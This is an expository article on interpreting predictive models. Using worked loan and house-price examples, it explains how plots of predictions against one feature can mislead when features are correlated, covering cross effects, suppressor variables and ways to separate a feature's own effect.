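# What test-set plots can and cannot show about how a model responds to a feature

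## Three questions that are easily confused

A predictive model is a mathematical function that takes a description of a case and estimates something not yet known about it, such as the price a house will fetch or the chance that a borrower will default. In machine learning, a computer fits this function to past cases, and the result is often too complicated to read. A neural network, for example, has no single number for income or floor area to look up. Analysts therefore study such models by comparing their inputs with their predictions. One common way is to run the model on a set of cases and plot its predictions against one input variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that people exploring tables of data commonly begin with scatter plots of the outcome against single variables. Plotting the model's predictions instead is a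 variation on this.

A test-set plot shows how a model's predictions vary across the plotted cases. Readers often take it to show what the model would predict for a given case if only the feature's value were different. These two readings agree under some conditions but differ greatly under others. Readers can also easily take the plot to show what would happen in the world if the feature changed.

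### Basic terms

A *feature* is one input variable of a model. A house-price model might use floor area, number of bedrooms and distance to the station; a loan model might use salary, bank balance and years in the current job. The *prediction* is what the model returns for one case, say $310,000 for a house. The *outcome* is what then happens, say a sale at $298,000. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, write y for the measured outcome and ŷ for the prediction. The difference matters here because a plot of predictions contains no outcomes.

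The *training set* is the collection of cases with known outcomes that the computer fits the model to. The *test set* is a second such collection that the developers keep out of training. A lender with records of 10,000 old loans might fit a model to 8,000 of them and hold back 2,000. The held-back cases help the developers detect a model that has merely memorised its training data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated example in which a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had a much higher error on the test data than on the training data, where its error was low.

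The *joint distribution* of the features describes how often each combination of values occurs. A town where one house in ten exceeds 200 square metres and one in five has a single bedroom may have almost no houses with both properties. A *conditional average* is the average of some quantity among cases that share a given value, such as the mean price of three-bedroom houses. The models discussed here estimate a conditional average. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, describes the fitted function f(x) as an approximation to E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases whose features all have the values x.

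*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Floor area and number of bedrooms have a high positive correlation. Two quantities can be related even if their correlation is near zero, and Molnar and colleagues list assuming otherwise among their pitfalls. For example, household electricity use may be high on very cold and very hot days and low in between, so it depends strongly on temperature but has almost no correlation with it.

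The *support* of the data is the region of feature combinations where the data contain cases. Apley calls it the "envelope" of the training data. The one-bedroom house of 200 square metres lies outside the support, or very nearly so, although each of its two values is ordinary on its own. The function accepts any numbers, so it still returns a price for such a house, but that price is based on hardly any sales.

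### One loan applicant, three answers

Suppose the feature under study is salary. Someone who asks "what does salary do in this model?" may have any of these in mind:

- *The comparison between cases.* How do predictions differ between applicants who differ in salary? In symbols this is the conditional average E[f(X) | X1 = x1], followed across values of x1.
- *The response.* How does the prediction for one applicant change when someone alters the salary entry and leaves every other entry alone?
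- *The effect in the world.* How would the real outcome, repayment or default, change if the applicant's actual salary changed?

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender calculates a score by adding the salary to five times the bank balance, and grants the loan if the score is at least $225,000. This applicant scores $200,000, so the lender refuses the loan.

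The response follows directly from the rule. Raising the salary entry by $10,000 raises the score by $10,000, to $210,000, which is still too low. If only the salary entry changes, it must reach $100,000 for the loan to be approved.

The comparison between applicants also depends on how their bank balances differ. Suppose that people who earn $85,000 have on average $5,000 more in the bank than people who earn $75,000, perhaps because they are older and have saved for longer. Their average score is then $35,000 higher, with $10,000 coming from the salary and $25,000 (five times $5,000) from the balance. A plot of scores against salary would therefore rise three and a half times as steeply as the model's response to salary alone.

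If the applicant gets a real raise of $10,000, their balance changes too. In Karimi and colleagues' example, people looking for a home save 30% of their salary, so the raise adds $3,000 to the balance. Together, these changes increase the score by $25,000, which brings it exactly to the threshold. The applicant therefore qualifies with a salary of $85,000, whereas changing the salary entry alone would require raising it to $100,000.

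Even that is a fact about the score, and the lender's rule is not enough to determine whether the applicant would repay the loan. Repayment may depend heavily on how the applicant's income rises. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare an applicant who finds a better-paid job with one who waits for a raise. The first applicant's length of employment resets to zero, while the second gains both income and tenure. If people keep paying because their jobs are secure, moving to a new employer could raise the score and lower the chance of repayment.

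To distinguish the response from the effect in the world, it helps to separate an object's true features from the inputs given to the algorithm, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) do in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The features and inputs normally have the same values, but an analyst can type a different salary into the form without changing the person's actual salary. The only causal knowledge the analyst needs to find the response is that the inputs cause the program's output. The analyst doesn't need to know how salary, savings and repayment influence one another outside the computer.

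*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026), the most recent formal treatment, defines what a "no" to each question would mean. A feature is irrelevant in the functional sense if some function g of the other features satisfies f(x) = g(x₋ⱼ) for every possible input, where x₋ⱼ stands for all features except the j-th. This definition concerns the response and involves no data distribution. A feature is irrelevant in the marginal statistical sense if it is independent of the outcome. The same condition applied to the prediction is demographic parity, a well-known fairness criterion, and corresponds to the comparison between cases. A feature is causally irrelevant if the distribution of the outcome, P(Y | do(Xⱼ = xⱼ)), is the same whatever value someone sets the feature to, where "do" means that the value is set rather than just observed. Raskutti and colleagues derive conditions under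 which such notions coincide and give counterexamples where they differ. They also warn against benchmarking two methods against each other unless both are known to target the same notion.

An experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, supports this warning. They trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features behind it. They calculated the values in two ways. The first kept the correlations between features, so a feature could be credited for what tends to accompany it. The second broke the correlations, as altering a single input does. They then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with average values, in ranked order. Following the second ranking lowered the predicted risk much more, which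 is unsurprising because this test also altered inputs. On another task, finding the 40 genes among 1,000 that they had used to generate a simulated drug response, the first method recovered more of the right genes, so neither method was better in general.

### When test cases are a choice, and when they are all there is

An analyst can answer only one of the three questions, how the model responds to a feature, just by running the model. The analyst copies a case, changes one value, runs the model on the copy and subtracts the old prediction from the new one. This requires no new outcomes and no knowledge of the model's internal structure. Analysts who have a working copy of a model but look only at test cases have therefore usually chosen to do so.

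Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, write that training data, test data or simulated data can be used to observe how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, and that the three are "not mutually exclusive". Simulated data are cases that a user makes up by specifying their properties, such as a "fictional" patient in Prospector, their tool for inspecting models. The user drags sliders to set the patient's values and watches the predicted risk of disease change. A test case with one altered value falls between test data and simulated data, because one value is invented and the rest are observed. Krause et al. found simulated data much less common than the other two at the time, and thought it a promising direction. They also recognised that some invented patients make no sense, and Prospector greys out values known to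 be impossible.

Sometimes the analyst has only a file of logged predictions, without the model that produced them, and so cannot test new inputs. *Distill-and-Compare* (2017) treats this as the realistic situation for auditing commercial risk scores. The auditor has a dataset with scores, true outcomes and some or all of the features, but cannot submit anything new. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It partly reconstructed the scores from records of Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS may depend nonlinearly on age, contrary to its stated methodology. Anyone with the model could have checked this by changing the age and running it again. The researchers did not have the model, so they also could not establish whether certain low scores were mistakes.

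In other cases the model can be reached only through an interface, and its owner refuses queries or charges for them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, meaning that the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. If the owner charges for each query, the auditor has to limit how many to submit. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), on fairness audits of large language models, starts from a fixed pool of texts, uses an algorithm to select which ones to submit next, and keeps a log to avoid accidentally submitting the same text twice. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes that the platform release a synthetic dataset that mimics its behaviour while protecting privacy. The auditor then no longer depends on queries, but again has to work from a fixed set of cases.

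The last obstacle is that some features are hard to change on their own. If an analyst changes an applicant's age from 45 to 20 but leaves twenty years in the current job, the form describes someone who couldn't exist. The politeness of a covering letter isn't a field on the form, so changing it means rewriting the letter, which changes other things too. The model will run on whatever the analyst submits, but it may be hard to say what case the new prediction applies to.

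### A running example

An artificial dataset makes the three questions exact. It has two features, x1 and x2, and x1 is the one under study. Each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, so that about 95% of values lie between −2 and 2. The correlation between them is 0.9. The outcome is

y = x2 + ε,

where ε is random noise that averages zero and is independent of both features. One may think of x1 as number of bedrooms, x2 as floor area and y as price, all on a rescaled axis, in a town where buyers pay for space and do not care how many walls divide it.

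To generate such data, draw x1 and a second, independent standard normal number z for each case, and compute

x2 = 0.9·x1 + √(1 − 0.9²)·z ≈ 0.9·x1 + 0.436·z.

The variance of x2 is then 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, as it should be. The conditional average follows from the general formula for normal variables, which Chen and colleagues also use. With both averages at 0 and both variances at 1 it reduces to

E[x2 | x1] = 0.9·x1.

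Among cases with x1 = 2, x2 averages 1.8, and about 95% have an x2 between 0.95 and 2.65. A case with x1 = 2 and x2 = −2 would lie almost nine standard deviations below that average. No test set of realistic size will contain such a case, although it is possible in principle under a normal distribution. On a scatter plot, the cases fill a narrow diagonal band.

The noise averages zero whatever the features are, so the best possible prediction of y from both features is x2 itself, and x1 adds nothing. x1 and x2 could rise and fall together because x1 influences x2, because x2 influences x1, or because a third factor drives both. Every number above would be the same in all three cases.

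## Drawing a test-set plot and reading what it does establish

### The procedure

The analyst needs the test cases, the model's predictions for them and, if possible, their outcomes.

1. Run the model on every test case without altering any entry. Store each prediction next to the case's x1 and its outcome.
2. Draw one dot per case, with x1 on the horizontal axis and the prediction on the vertical axis.
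3. Divide the range of x1 into bins.
4. In each bin, plot the average prediction with an interval around it, and print the number of cases.
5. Plot the average outcome of each bin on the same axes in another colour, also with an interval.

Analysts often use quantile bins, which hold equal numbers of cases. For insurance policies, which can run for different lengths of time, Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, instead gives each bin about the same total insured time. He also bins by predicted premium rather than by a feature. Tied values can reduce the number of quantile bins. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, cut weekly pay into ten quantile bins for a dataset of workers' compensation claims. More than 22% of the claims had the lowest value, 200, so several cut points coincided and only eight bins remained.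 A feature with few values, such as number of bedrooms, needs no bins because the analyst can average over the cases at each value.

The number of bins matters most for the outcomes, which are noisier than the predictions. Take 2,000 test cases from the running example and suppose the noise ε has standard deviation 1. With ten bins of 200 cases, the 95% interval for the average outcome in a central bin is about ±0.15, while neighbouring central bins differ by about 0.23. With 100 bins of 20 cases, the interval grows to ±0.48 and the difference between neighbouring bins shrinks to 0.02, so the curve jumps up and down at random. Too few bins can flatten a real bend. *On Binscatter* (2019) illustrates this risk and recommends choosing the number of bins that minimises the average squared error of the whole curve.

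An ordinary 95% interval for a single bin is the bin's average plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations divided by the square root of the number of cases in the bin. If ten bins each have a 5% chance of missing the true average, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is about 40%. To judge the shape of the whole curve, the analyst needs a confidence band, which is wider because it has to contain the entire curve.

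Smoothing is an alternative to bins. Local regression fits a small curve around each value of x1, typically to the nearest 10% or 20% of cases, and gives closer cases more weight. Wüthrich warns that it is often hard to tell whether a wiggle in the result is noise or a real model error. Isotonic regression doesn't require choosing a window, but it assumes that the curve never falls. That would be a bad assumption for accident risk by driver's age, which is high for young drivers, falls, and later rises again.

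As the test set grows and the bins narrow, the average prediction approaches E[f(X) | X1 = x1], the comparison between cases described in the previous section. This curve is called the marginal plot or M-plot. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, note that some writers use "marginal plot" for partial dependence, which is a different curve, so it helps to check the formula.

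### Conclusions the plot supports

The first use is to describe the predictions a population receives. Suppose a lender's test set is a random sample of its applicants, and 30 of the 200 applicants who earn between $40,000 and $45,000 have a predicted default risk above 20%. Then about 15% of all applicants in that salary range get a prediction that high, give or take five percentage points. This estimate comes from a count, so it holds however salary is related to the other features, but not if the lender starts to attract different applicants.

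The plot can also show how predictions and errors differ between groups. Fissler and colleagues include a trivial model that predicts the same cost, about 13,001, for every compensation claim. Its average error on the test set is only −24, where negative means the prediction is too low. Women's claims contribute −934 to this average and men's contribute +910, so the model underestimates the cost of women's claims and overestimates that of men's, on average. Both contributions are sums of errors divided by the total number of claims. To find the average error within each group, an analyst needs to divide by the number of claims in that group instead. This makes the women's error clearly larger than the men's, because fewer of the claims come from women.

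The same data show why the outcomes should come from held-out cases. One of the other models, a Poisson regression, has errors that cancel exactly for each gender on the training set because of how the model is fitted. On the test set they no longer cancel, and they contribute 105 for women and 20 for men.

When the plot includes outcomes, the analyst can check *calibration* at each feature value, meaning whether the average prediction for cases with that value equals their average outcome. Fissler and colleagues did this for weekly pay and judged a corrected boosted-tree model the least biased. A linear model fitted to the logarithm of the cost did very badly until they corrected it. Its predictions were about 11,000 too low on average, because converting an average logarithm back into money gives less than the average cost. A difference between the two curves in a single bin may be chance.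 Several neighbouring bins that differ in the same direction are better evidence of miscalibration, though a formal test still needs the standard deviations.

Calibration also depends on how the cases are weighted. An insurer can count each policy once or weight it by how long it was in force. Wüthrich constructs premiums that are exactly calibrated when each policy counts once. When policies are weighted by time in force, the same premiums are about 42 too low for policies priced at up to 1,000 and 25 too high for the rest.

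Finally, a plot can refute a universal claim. One 74-year-old in the test set with a low-risk score disproves the claim that the model never scores anyone over 70 as low risk. Finding no such case proves much less. If the model gave low-risk scores to 5% of applicants over 70, a random sample of 60 applicants in that age group would still include no low-risk scores about one time in twenty. The counterexample also doesn't refute the claim that a higher age raises the score, because the 74-year-old might have received an even lower score with 40 in the age field.

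### What the vertical spread reveals

Suppose a model gives two applicants, both exactly 40 years old, default risks of 5% and 30%. Their ages are the same, so some other feature must account for the difference. Vertical spread at one value of x1 therefore proves that the model uses at least one feature besides x1. This assumes that the model always returns the same prediction for the same input, which is not true of every system.

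The pattern of the spread can suggest where to look for its cause. If predictions for three-bedroom houses fall into two bands, around $250,000 and $400,000, colouring the dots by district may show that each band comes from one part of town. A spread that widens as x1 rises is harder to interpret, because the other features may vary more among cases with high x1, or the model may respond to them more strongly there.

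The analyst should judge the spread in predictions from dots at nearly the same x1, not from a whole bin, because predictions in a wide bin also differ with x1. For example, if a model predicts exactly 0.9·x1, its predictions have no spread at any single value of x1, but they have a standard deviation of 0.37 in the bin with the highest tenth of x1 values.

### Why a good model's curve describes the data

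The average curve has a limitation that no amount of test data removes. Suppose a model is as good as a model can be, so that f(x) = E[Y | X = x]: its prediction for every combination of features is the true average outcome for that combination. Then

E[f(X) | X1 = x1] = E[ E[Y | X] | X1 = x1 ] = E[Y | X1 = x1].

The first step replaces f by its definition. The second uses the tower property of conditional averages, by which the average of the subgroup averages, weighted by subgroup size, equals the average of the whole group.

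For example, suppose 60% of the three-bedroom houses in a town are 90 square metres and sell for $280,000 on average, and 40% are 120 square metres and sell for $350,000 on average. The perfect model predicts $280,000 for the smaller houses and $350,000 for the larger ones. Its average prediction for three-bedroom houses is 0.6 × 280,000 + 0.4 × 350,000 = $308,000, which is also their average price, and anyone could calculate that from the sales records without a model.

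Liu and colleagues derive this identity and conclude that the marginal curve amounts to modelling the outcome with one feature alone. They state the identity for models that predict the outcome on its own scale. If a classifier returns log-odds, the analyst has to convert them to probabilities before comparing the curve with observed frequencies.

In *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, Richman and Wüthrich (2023) trained a neural network to predict claim frequency on 678,007 French motor insurance policies and estimated its marginal curve for the driver's age. The curve followed the observed claim frequencies closely. They also drew a second curve. For each age, they set every driver's age to that value, left the other entries alone, and averaged the predictions. The two curves looked quite different at young ages. So a marginal curve can match the outcomes well and still be a poor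 guide to how the model's predictions change when only the age is changed.

The model's curve matches the data if the model is calibrated at each value of x1, meaning that its errors cancel among cases that share that value. Its individual predictions can still be wrong. Two models calibrated in this way have the same average curve, regardless of how, or whether, they use x1. The curve can distinguish two models only at values of x1 where at least one of them is wrong on average.

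### Two models with the same curve

In the running example, the outcome is y = x2 + ε and the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.9. Model A predicts 0.9·x1, which is the best prediction from x1 alone. Model B predicts x2, which is the best prediction from both features.

Model A's average prediction at a given x1 is 0.9·x1. Model B's is the average of x2 among cases with that x1, which is also 0.9·x1. Both curves are straight lines with slope 0.9, and both match the average outcomes.

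For a case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.3, raising x1 to 2 while leaving x2 alone raises model A's prediction from 0.9 to 1.8. Model B's prediction stays at 1.3 because x1 doesn't appear in its formula. Reading the slope of the plot as the response to x1 is therefore correct for model A but wrong for model B, whose response is zero.

The two plots visibly differ only in their spread. Model A's dots lie exactly on the line, while Model B's scatter around it with a standard deviation of √0.19 ≈ 0.44, because houses with the same number of bedrooms differ in floor area. We can't safely infer from dots on a line that a model uses x1, or from scattered dots that it uses something else instead.

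Dots on a line show only that x1 is enough to work out the prediction for the cases in the data. Suppose a dataset records floor area in both square metres and square feet, and a model uses only the square feet value. Its predictions fall on a line when plotted against square metres, but changing the square metres value alone doesn't change the prediction.

Scattered dots show that the model uses another feature, but it may use x1 as well. Consider a model C that predicts 1.8·x1 − x2. To compare it with model B, write r = x2 − 0.9·x1 for the amount by which a house's floor area exceeds the average for its number of bedrooms. Then

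model B: x2 = 0.9·x1 + r,

model C: 1.8·x1 − x2 = 0.9·x1 − r.

In this dataset, r is independent of x1, and positive and negative values of r of the same size are equally likely. Adding r therefore produces the same distribution of dots as subtracting it, so a reader couldn't tell the plots of B and C apart, however large the test set. But raising x1 by one unit changes model C's prediction by 1.8 and doesn't change model B's.

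| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.9·x1 | x2 | 1.8·x1 − x2 |
| Slope of the average curve | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Spread at a given x1 (standard deviation) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Change when x1 rises by 1 and x2 stays fixed | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Mean squared error beyond the noise | 0.19 | 0 | 0.76 |

Model C is a bad model because, among houses with the same number of bedrooms, it predicts lower prices for the larger ones. C is calibrated at every value of x1, so this flaw doesn't show up in the average outcomes, only when each prediction is compared with its own outcome (last row of the table). This is why Fissler and colleagues consider calibration a very limited way to compare models and recommend also scoring the accuracy of individual predictions.

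A flat curve can mislead in the same way. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* gives an example with two sensors. One records a signal, which is either −1 or 1, plus interference. The other records only the interference. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal perfectly. Plotted against the second reading, its predictions show no trend, because the signal is unrelated to the interference. Yet raising that reading by one unit, with the first held fixed, lowers the prediction by one. The paper counts the flat curve in the M-plot's favour, because it defines an important feature as one statistically associated with the outcome. But someone who wants to know whether the model uses the second sensor could wrongly conclude from the flat curve that it doesn't.

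## When correlated features produce the slope

Models A, B and C have the same average curve, although raising x1 by one unit changes their predictions by 0.9, 0 and 1.8 respectively. The slope of each curve combines the model's response to x1 with its response to x2, because x2 tends to rise with x1 in the data. Liu and colleagues derived a formula that separates these two responses.

### Splitting the slope

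With two features, suppose that x2 follows x1 along some curve m, plus noise:

x2 = m(x1) + e,

where e averages zero and is independent of x1. In the running example, m(x1) = 0.9·x1 and e = 0.436·z. The height of the test-set curve at x1 is the average prediction among cases with that x1, so

M(x1) = E[ f(x1, m(x1) + e) ].

Because e is independent of x1, the average runs over the same distribution of e everywhere on the horizontal axis. A step to the right therefore changes the prediction in only two ways: it raises the x1 entry, and it shifts x2 by moving along m. For each value of e, the chain rule of calculus adds these changes together:

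d/dx1 f(x1, m(x1) + e) = ∂f/∂x1 + ∂f/∂x2 · m′(x1).

Here ∂f/∂x1 is the rate at which the prediction changes when x1 rises and x2 stays the same, and ∂f/∂x2 is the rate when x2 rises and x1 stays the same. The factor m′(x1) is the rate at which the average x2 rises with x1. Averaging over e gives the slope of the test-set curve:

M′(x1) = E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = x1] + m′(x1) · E[∂f/∂x2 | X1 = x1].

If the model has more features, each has its own curve m_k and adds its own term:

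M′(x1) = E[∂f/∂x1 | X1 = x1] + Σ m_k′(x1) · E[∂f/∂x_k | X1 = x1].

The first term is the *own effect* of x1. Each term in the sum is a *cross effect*, which reaches the plot through another feature. Liu and colleagues turn these slopes into curves by accumulating each term from left to right along the x1 axis, and prove that the curves sum to the marginal curve up to a constant.

In the loan example, salary's own effect is one point per dollar. Its cross effect through the bank balance is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points per dollar, so the slope is 3.5.

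### What the formula assumes

The noise has to be independent of x1, not just zero on average. Suppose x2 = x1·z, where z is a standard normal variable independent of x1, and the model predicts x2². The average of x2 is zero at every x1, so m is flat and the formula gives a slope of zero. But x2 varies more widely as x1 moves away from zero, and the average of x2² is x1², so the true curve is a parabola. This problem does not arise for models that are linear in the features, because their average prediction depends only on the averages of the features.

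The formula also needs derivatives, so it doesn't apply directly to categories such as district. And the analyst has to estimate the curves m_k. Liu and colleagues used straight lines, which give wrong cross effects if the real relationship is curved. As a check, they add up the estimated parts and compare the total with a marginal curve estimated directly from the predictions.

When a model multiplies features, the own effect can hide responses that cancel across cases. If a model predicts x1·x2 in the running example, its average curve is 0.9·x1², and the own effect and cross effect each contribute half of the slope. At x1 = 0, the own effect is zero only because raising x1 raises the prediction for cases with a positive x2 and lowers it for cases with a negative x2, and these changes average to zero.

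Liu and colleagues applied the method to home-lending data with 24 features. Three features had total effects of similar size, but cross effects made up most of the total for only one of them. When the researchers refitted the neural network, several of that feature's components changed noticeably from run to run. Such changes would be expected when features carry overlapping information, because different fits can rely on each feature to different degrees.

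### The same problem in regression

Statisticians know the cross effect as *omitted-variable bias*. Suppose that

y = b1·x1 + b2·x2 + noise,

and someone regresses y on x1 alone. The fitted slope approaches b1 + b2·d, where d is the slope of a regression of x2 on x1. The term b2·d is the bias from leaving out x2. For a linear model it is exactly the cross effect, with d in place of m′.

Apley compares the marginal plot to such a regression and concludes that the plot is of little use for finding a feature's main effect when features depend on one another. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), a review of models that predict the time until an event such as death, also warns that the curve estimates the combined effect of the correlated features.

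The word "bias" makes sense only if the reader wants to know how the model responds to the feature, rather than how its predictions compare between cases. The coefficients b1 and b2 also describe the model here, because the regression is fitted to its predictions rather than to actual house prices.

### Three models, three misleading slopes

This section uses model B from the running example and two new models. Model D predicts −0.5·x1 + x2, and model E predicts −0.9·x1 + x2. The coefficient of x2 is 1 in all three models, and x2 rises by 0.9 on average when x1 rises by 1, so the cross effect is 0.9 in each model.

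| | Prediction | Own effect of x1 | Cross effect through x2 | Slope of the plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | x2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model D | −0.5·x1 + x2 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Model E | −0.9·x1 + x2 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

At any given x1, the predictions of each of the three models have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the vertical spread doesn't distinguish the models.

Model B's plot against x1 rises even though the model doesn't use x1. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), a survey written for the insurance industry, gives a similar example of a model that uses people's weight and ignores their height. Its marginal plot against height resembles its plot against weight, because taller people tend to weigh more.

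Sometimes an auditor wants to find a slope that comes from correlated features. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (König, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses zip code and job experience but not ethnicity. Its predictions still differ by ethnicity, because ethnicity and zip code are correlated. A measure of the model's response to ethnicity would be zero, so it would miss this difference. A measure based on association would detect the difference but wouldn't show whether it comes through zip code or job experience. The paper therefore splits the association by the input it passes through, much as the formula above has a separate cross effect for each of the other features.

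**Model D lowers its prediction when x1 rises, but its plot rises.** It would be accurate in a town where buyers pay for space but dislike small rooms, so that y = −0.5·x1 + x2 + ε. For a house with x1 = 0 and x2 = 0.9, the model predicts 0.9. Changing the bedroom entry to x1 = 1 while keeping the floor area fixed lowers the prediction to 0.4. Yet predictions for houses with x1 = 1 are on average 0.4 higher than for houses with x1 = 0, because the houses are larger. A plot's slope has the wrong sign whenever the cross effects together oppose the own effect and outweigh it. In this dataset, that happens for every model of the form b·x1 + x2 with b between −0.9 and 0.

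Model E responds strongly to x1, but its plot is flat because the own effect and the cross effect cancel exactly. This would be an unlikely coincidence with randomly chosen coefficients, but fitting a model to data can produce it systematically.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose buyers in another town pay only for spaciousness, meaning floor area beyond what is usual for the number of bedrooms. The outcome is then y = −0.9·x1 + x2 + ε, and model E is the best possible model. The number of bedrooms on its own is useless for predicting the price. Floor area on its own accounts for only 19% of the variation that the two features together can predict, because floor area varies mostly with the number of bedrooms.

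Here x1 is a *suppressor variable*, a feature that has no association with the outcome but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use a patient's age to adjust their reading for that rise.

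*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* analyses a more general version of the two-sensor example, in which the noise in the two readings is correlated but need not be identical. The noise has correlation c and standard deviations s1 in the informative reading and s2 in the suppressor. The best linear classifier subtracts c·s1/s2 times the suppressor reading from the informative reading. In cases where the suppressor reading is one unit higher, the informative reading is c·s1/s2 higher on average. The own effect and the cross effect therefore cancel for every c, and the marginal plot is flat. In one of the paper's examples, the model gives the suppressor more than twice the weight of the informative feature.

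The paper favors the flat plot because it calls a feature important only if the feature is associated with the outcome. It argues that people told a feature is "important" tend to assume such an association. For example, a pathologist shown a map of the "important" parts of a tissue image may look for familiar patterns in it and become more confident in a false belief. Partial dependence, which averages predictions after changing the feature in every case, fails by this standard because its curve for the suppressor has a slope. The popular explanation methods SHAP and LIME also fail.

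Haufe and colleagues apply the argument to discrimination. A hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute, such as sex, because it uses the attribute as information about job performance. Or it may use sex to remove sex-related variation from another input, which makes its predictions vary less with sex. A nonzero weight is consistent with both uses, but a strong response to sex together with a flat test-set plot suggests that the model is removing sex-related variation.

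One remedy, the Pattern method that Haufe and colleagues recommend for linear models, is close to a return to the test-set plot. It scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is zero exactly when the straight line that best fits the test-set plot is flat. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea to non-linear models. They fit a linear model that approximates the original near one case, then convert the linear model's weights in a similar way. On a benchmark with known informative features, this reduced the number of features wrongly marked as important.

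But whether a suppressor is a false positive depends on the question. Raskutti and colleagues argue that no single definition of relevance is correct. They offer one based on prediction error, by which a feature is irrelevant if the best model without it does as well as the best model with it. In the town where buyers pay for spaciousness, x1 is irrelevant as a single predictor but relevant by this definition. Without x1, the lowest achievable mean squared error beyond the noise rises from 0 to 0.15. A developer who saw the flat plot and replaced x1 with its average in model E, without refitting, would raise the error to 0.81. Haufe and colleagues themselves note that developers who want to remove unused inputs need to know which features the model uses, and a flat plot can't show this.

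The argument for the flat plot also relies on a linear example whose suppressor has no association with the outcome. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this will rarely be true of real suppressors. It also cites Grömping's finding that marginal plots can mislead readers about main effects, especially when features interact.

### Separating the effects with test cases alone

An analyst who can run the model can estimate x1's own effect by making small changes to x1 in observed cases. Someone with only a file of test cases can look for cases that differ in x1 but hardly differ in the other features, and compare their predictions. The file must contain those other features as well as x1 and the predictions.

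**Stratifying** means dividing the cases into groups with similar x2 and plotting predictions against x1 within each group. Apley calls these displays conditioning plots, or coplots. The groups have to be narrow. For model D, whose response is −0.5, splitting the test set at the median of x2 gives a slope of about +0.18 in each half, which still has the wrong sign. Splitting it into fifths gives −0.41 in the middle fifth but +0.04 in the top fifth, because the top fifth covers a long tail in which x2 still varies considerably. A slice only 0.1 wide around x2 = 0 gives almost exactly −0.5, but it contains only about 80 of the 2,000 test cases.

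**Matching** compares pairs of cases instead of groups. Suppose two houses both have x2 = 0.9, but one has x1 = 0.7 and the other has x1 = 1.3. Model D predicts 0.55 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Dividing the difference of −0.30 by the difference of 0.6 in x1 gives −0.5. A mismatch of only 0.1 in x2, with the second house at 1.0, would change the estimate to −0.33. Houses that match closely on x2 also tend to be close on x1. Two houses with the same x2 differ in x1 by only 0.49 on average, compared with 1.13 for two random houses.

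Both methods become difficult with many features. Dividing each of ten other features into five ranges gives nearly ten million combinations, so most groups will be empty or contain a single case.

**A two-feature plot** shows x1 on the horizontal axis, x2 on the vertical axis and the prediction as the colour of each dot. Cases with the same prediction lie along a line of one colour. For model B these lines are horizontal, because only x2 matters. For model D they rise with a slope of 0.5, because half a unit of x2 offsets one unit of x1. For model E they rise with a slope of 0.9, which is also the slope of the average x2 against x1. The colour therefore stays the same along the middle of the diagonal band of cases, which is why model E's ordinary plot is flat. The two-feature plot also distinguishes models B and C, whose ordinary plots look the same.

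**Regression** can handle more features than a plot can. The analyst fits the model's predictions (not the outcomes) as a weighted sum of all the inputs and reads off the coefficient of x1. For models B, D and E this gives exactly 0, −0.5 and −0.9, because the models are linear and their predictions contain no noise. With a complicated model, the coefficient is only a summary and can be wrong. If the predictions curve with floor area but the regression has only a straight-line term for it, the coefficient for number of bedrooms may absorb part of the curve. Adding squares and products of features reduces this risk, and plotting the regression's errors can show patterns it still doesn't fit.

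### The cost of correlation

All these methods rely on the variation in x1 that remains among cases with the same x2. With a correlation of 0.9, that is 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance of x1, so the standard deviation of x1 falls from 1 across all cases to √0.19 ≈ 0.44 among cases with the same x2.

In a regression of the predictions on both features, the standard error of the coefficient of x1 is approximately

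s / (√n · √(1 − ρ²)),

where n is the number of cases, ρ is the correlation between the features, and s is the standard deviation of whatever the regression leaves unexplained. For a model that isn't exactly linear, s is above zero even though the predictions contain no noise. Compared with uncorrelated features and the same s, the standard error is 1/√0.19 ≈ 2.3 times as large. Obtaining the same precision would take about 5.3 times as many cases. With a correlation of 0.99, the standard error would be about 7 times as large, and the analyst would need about 50 times as many cases.

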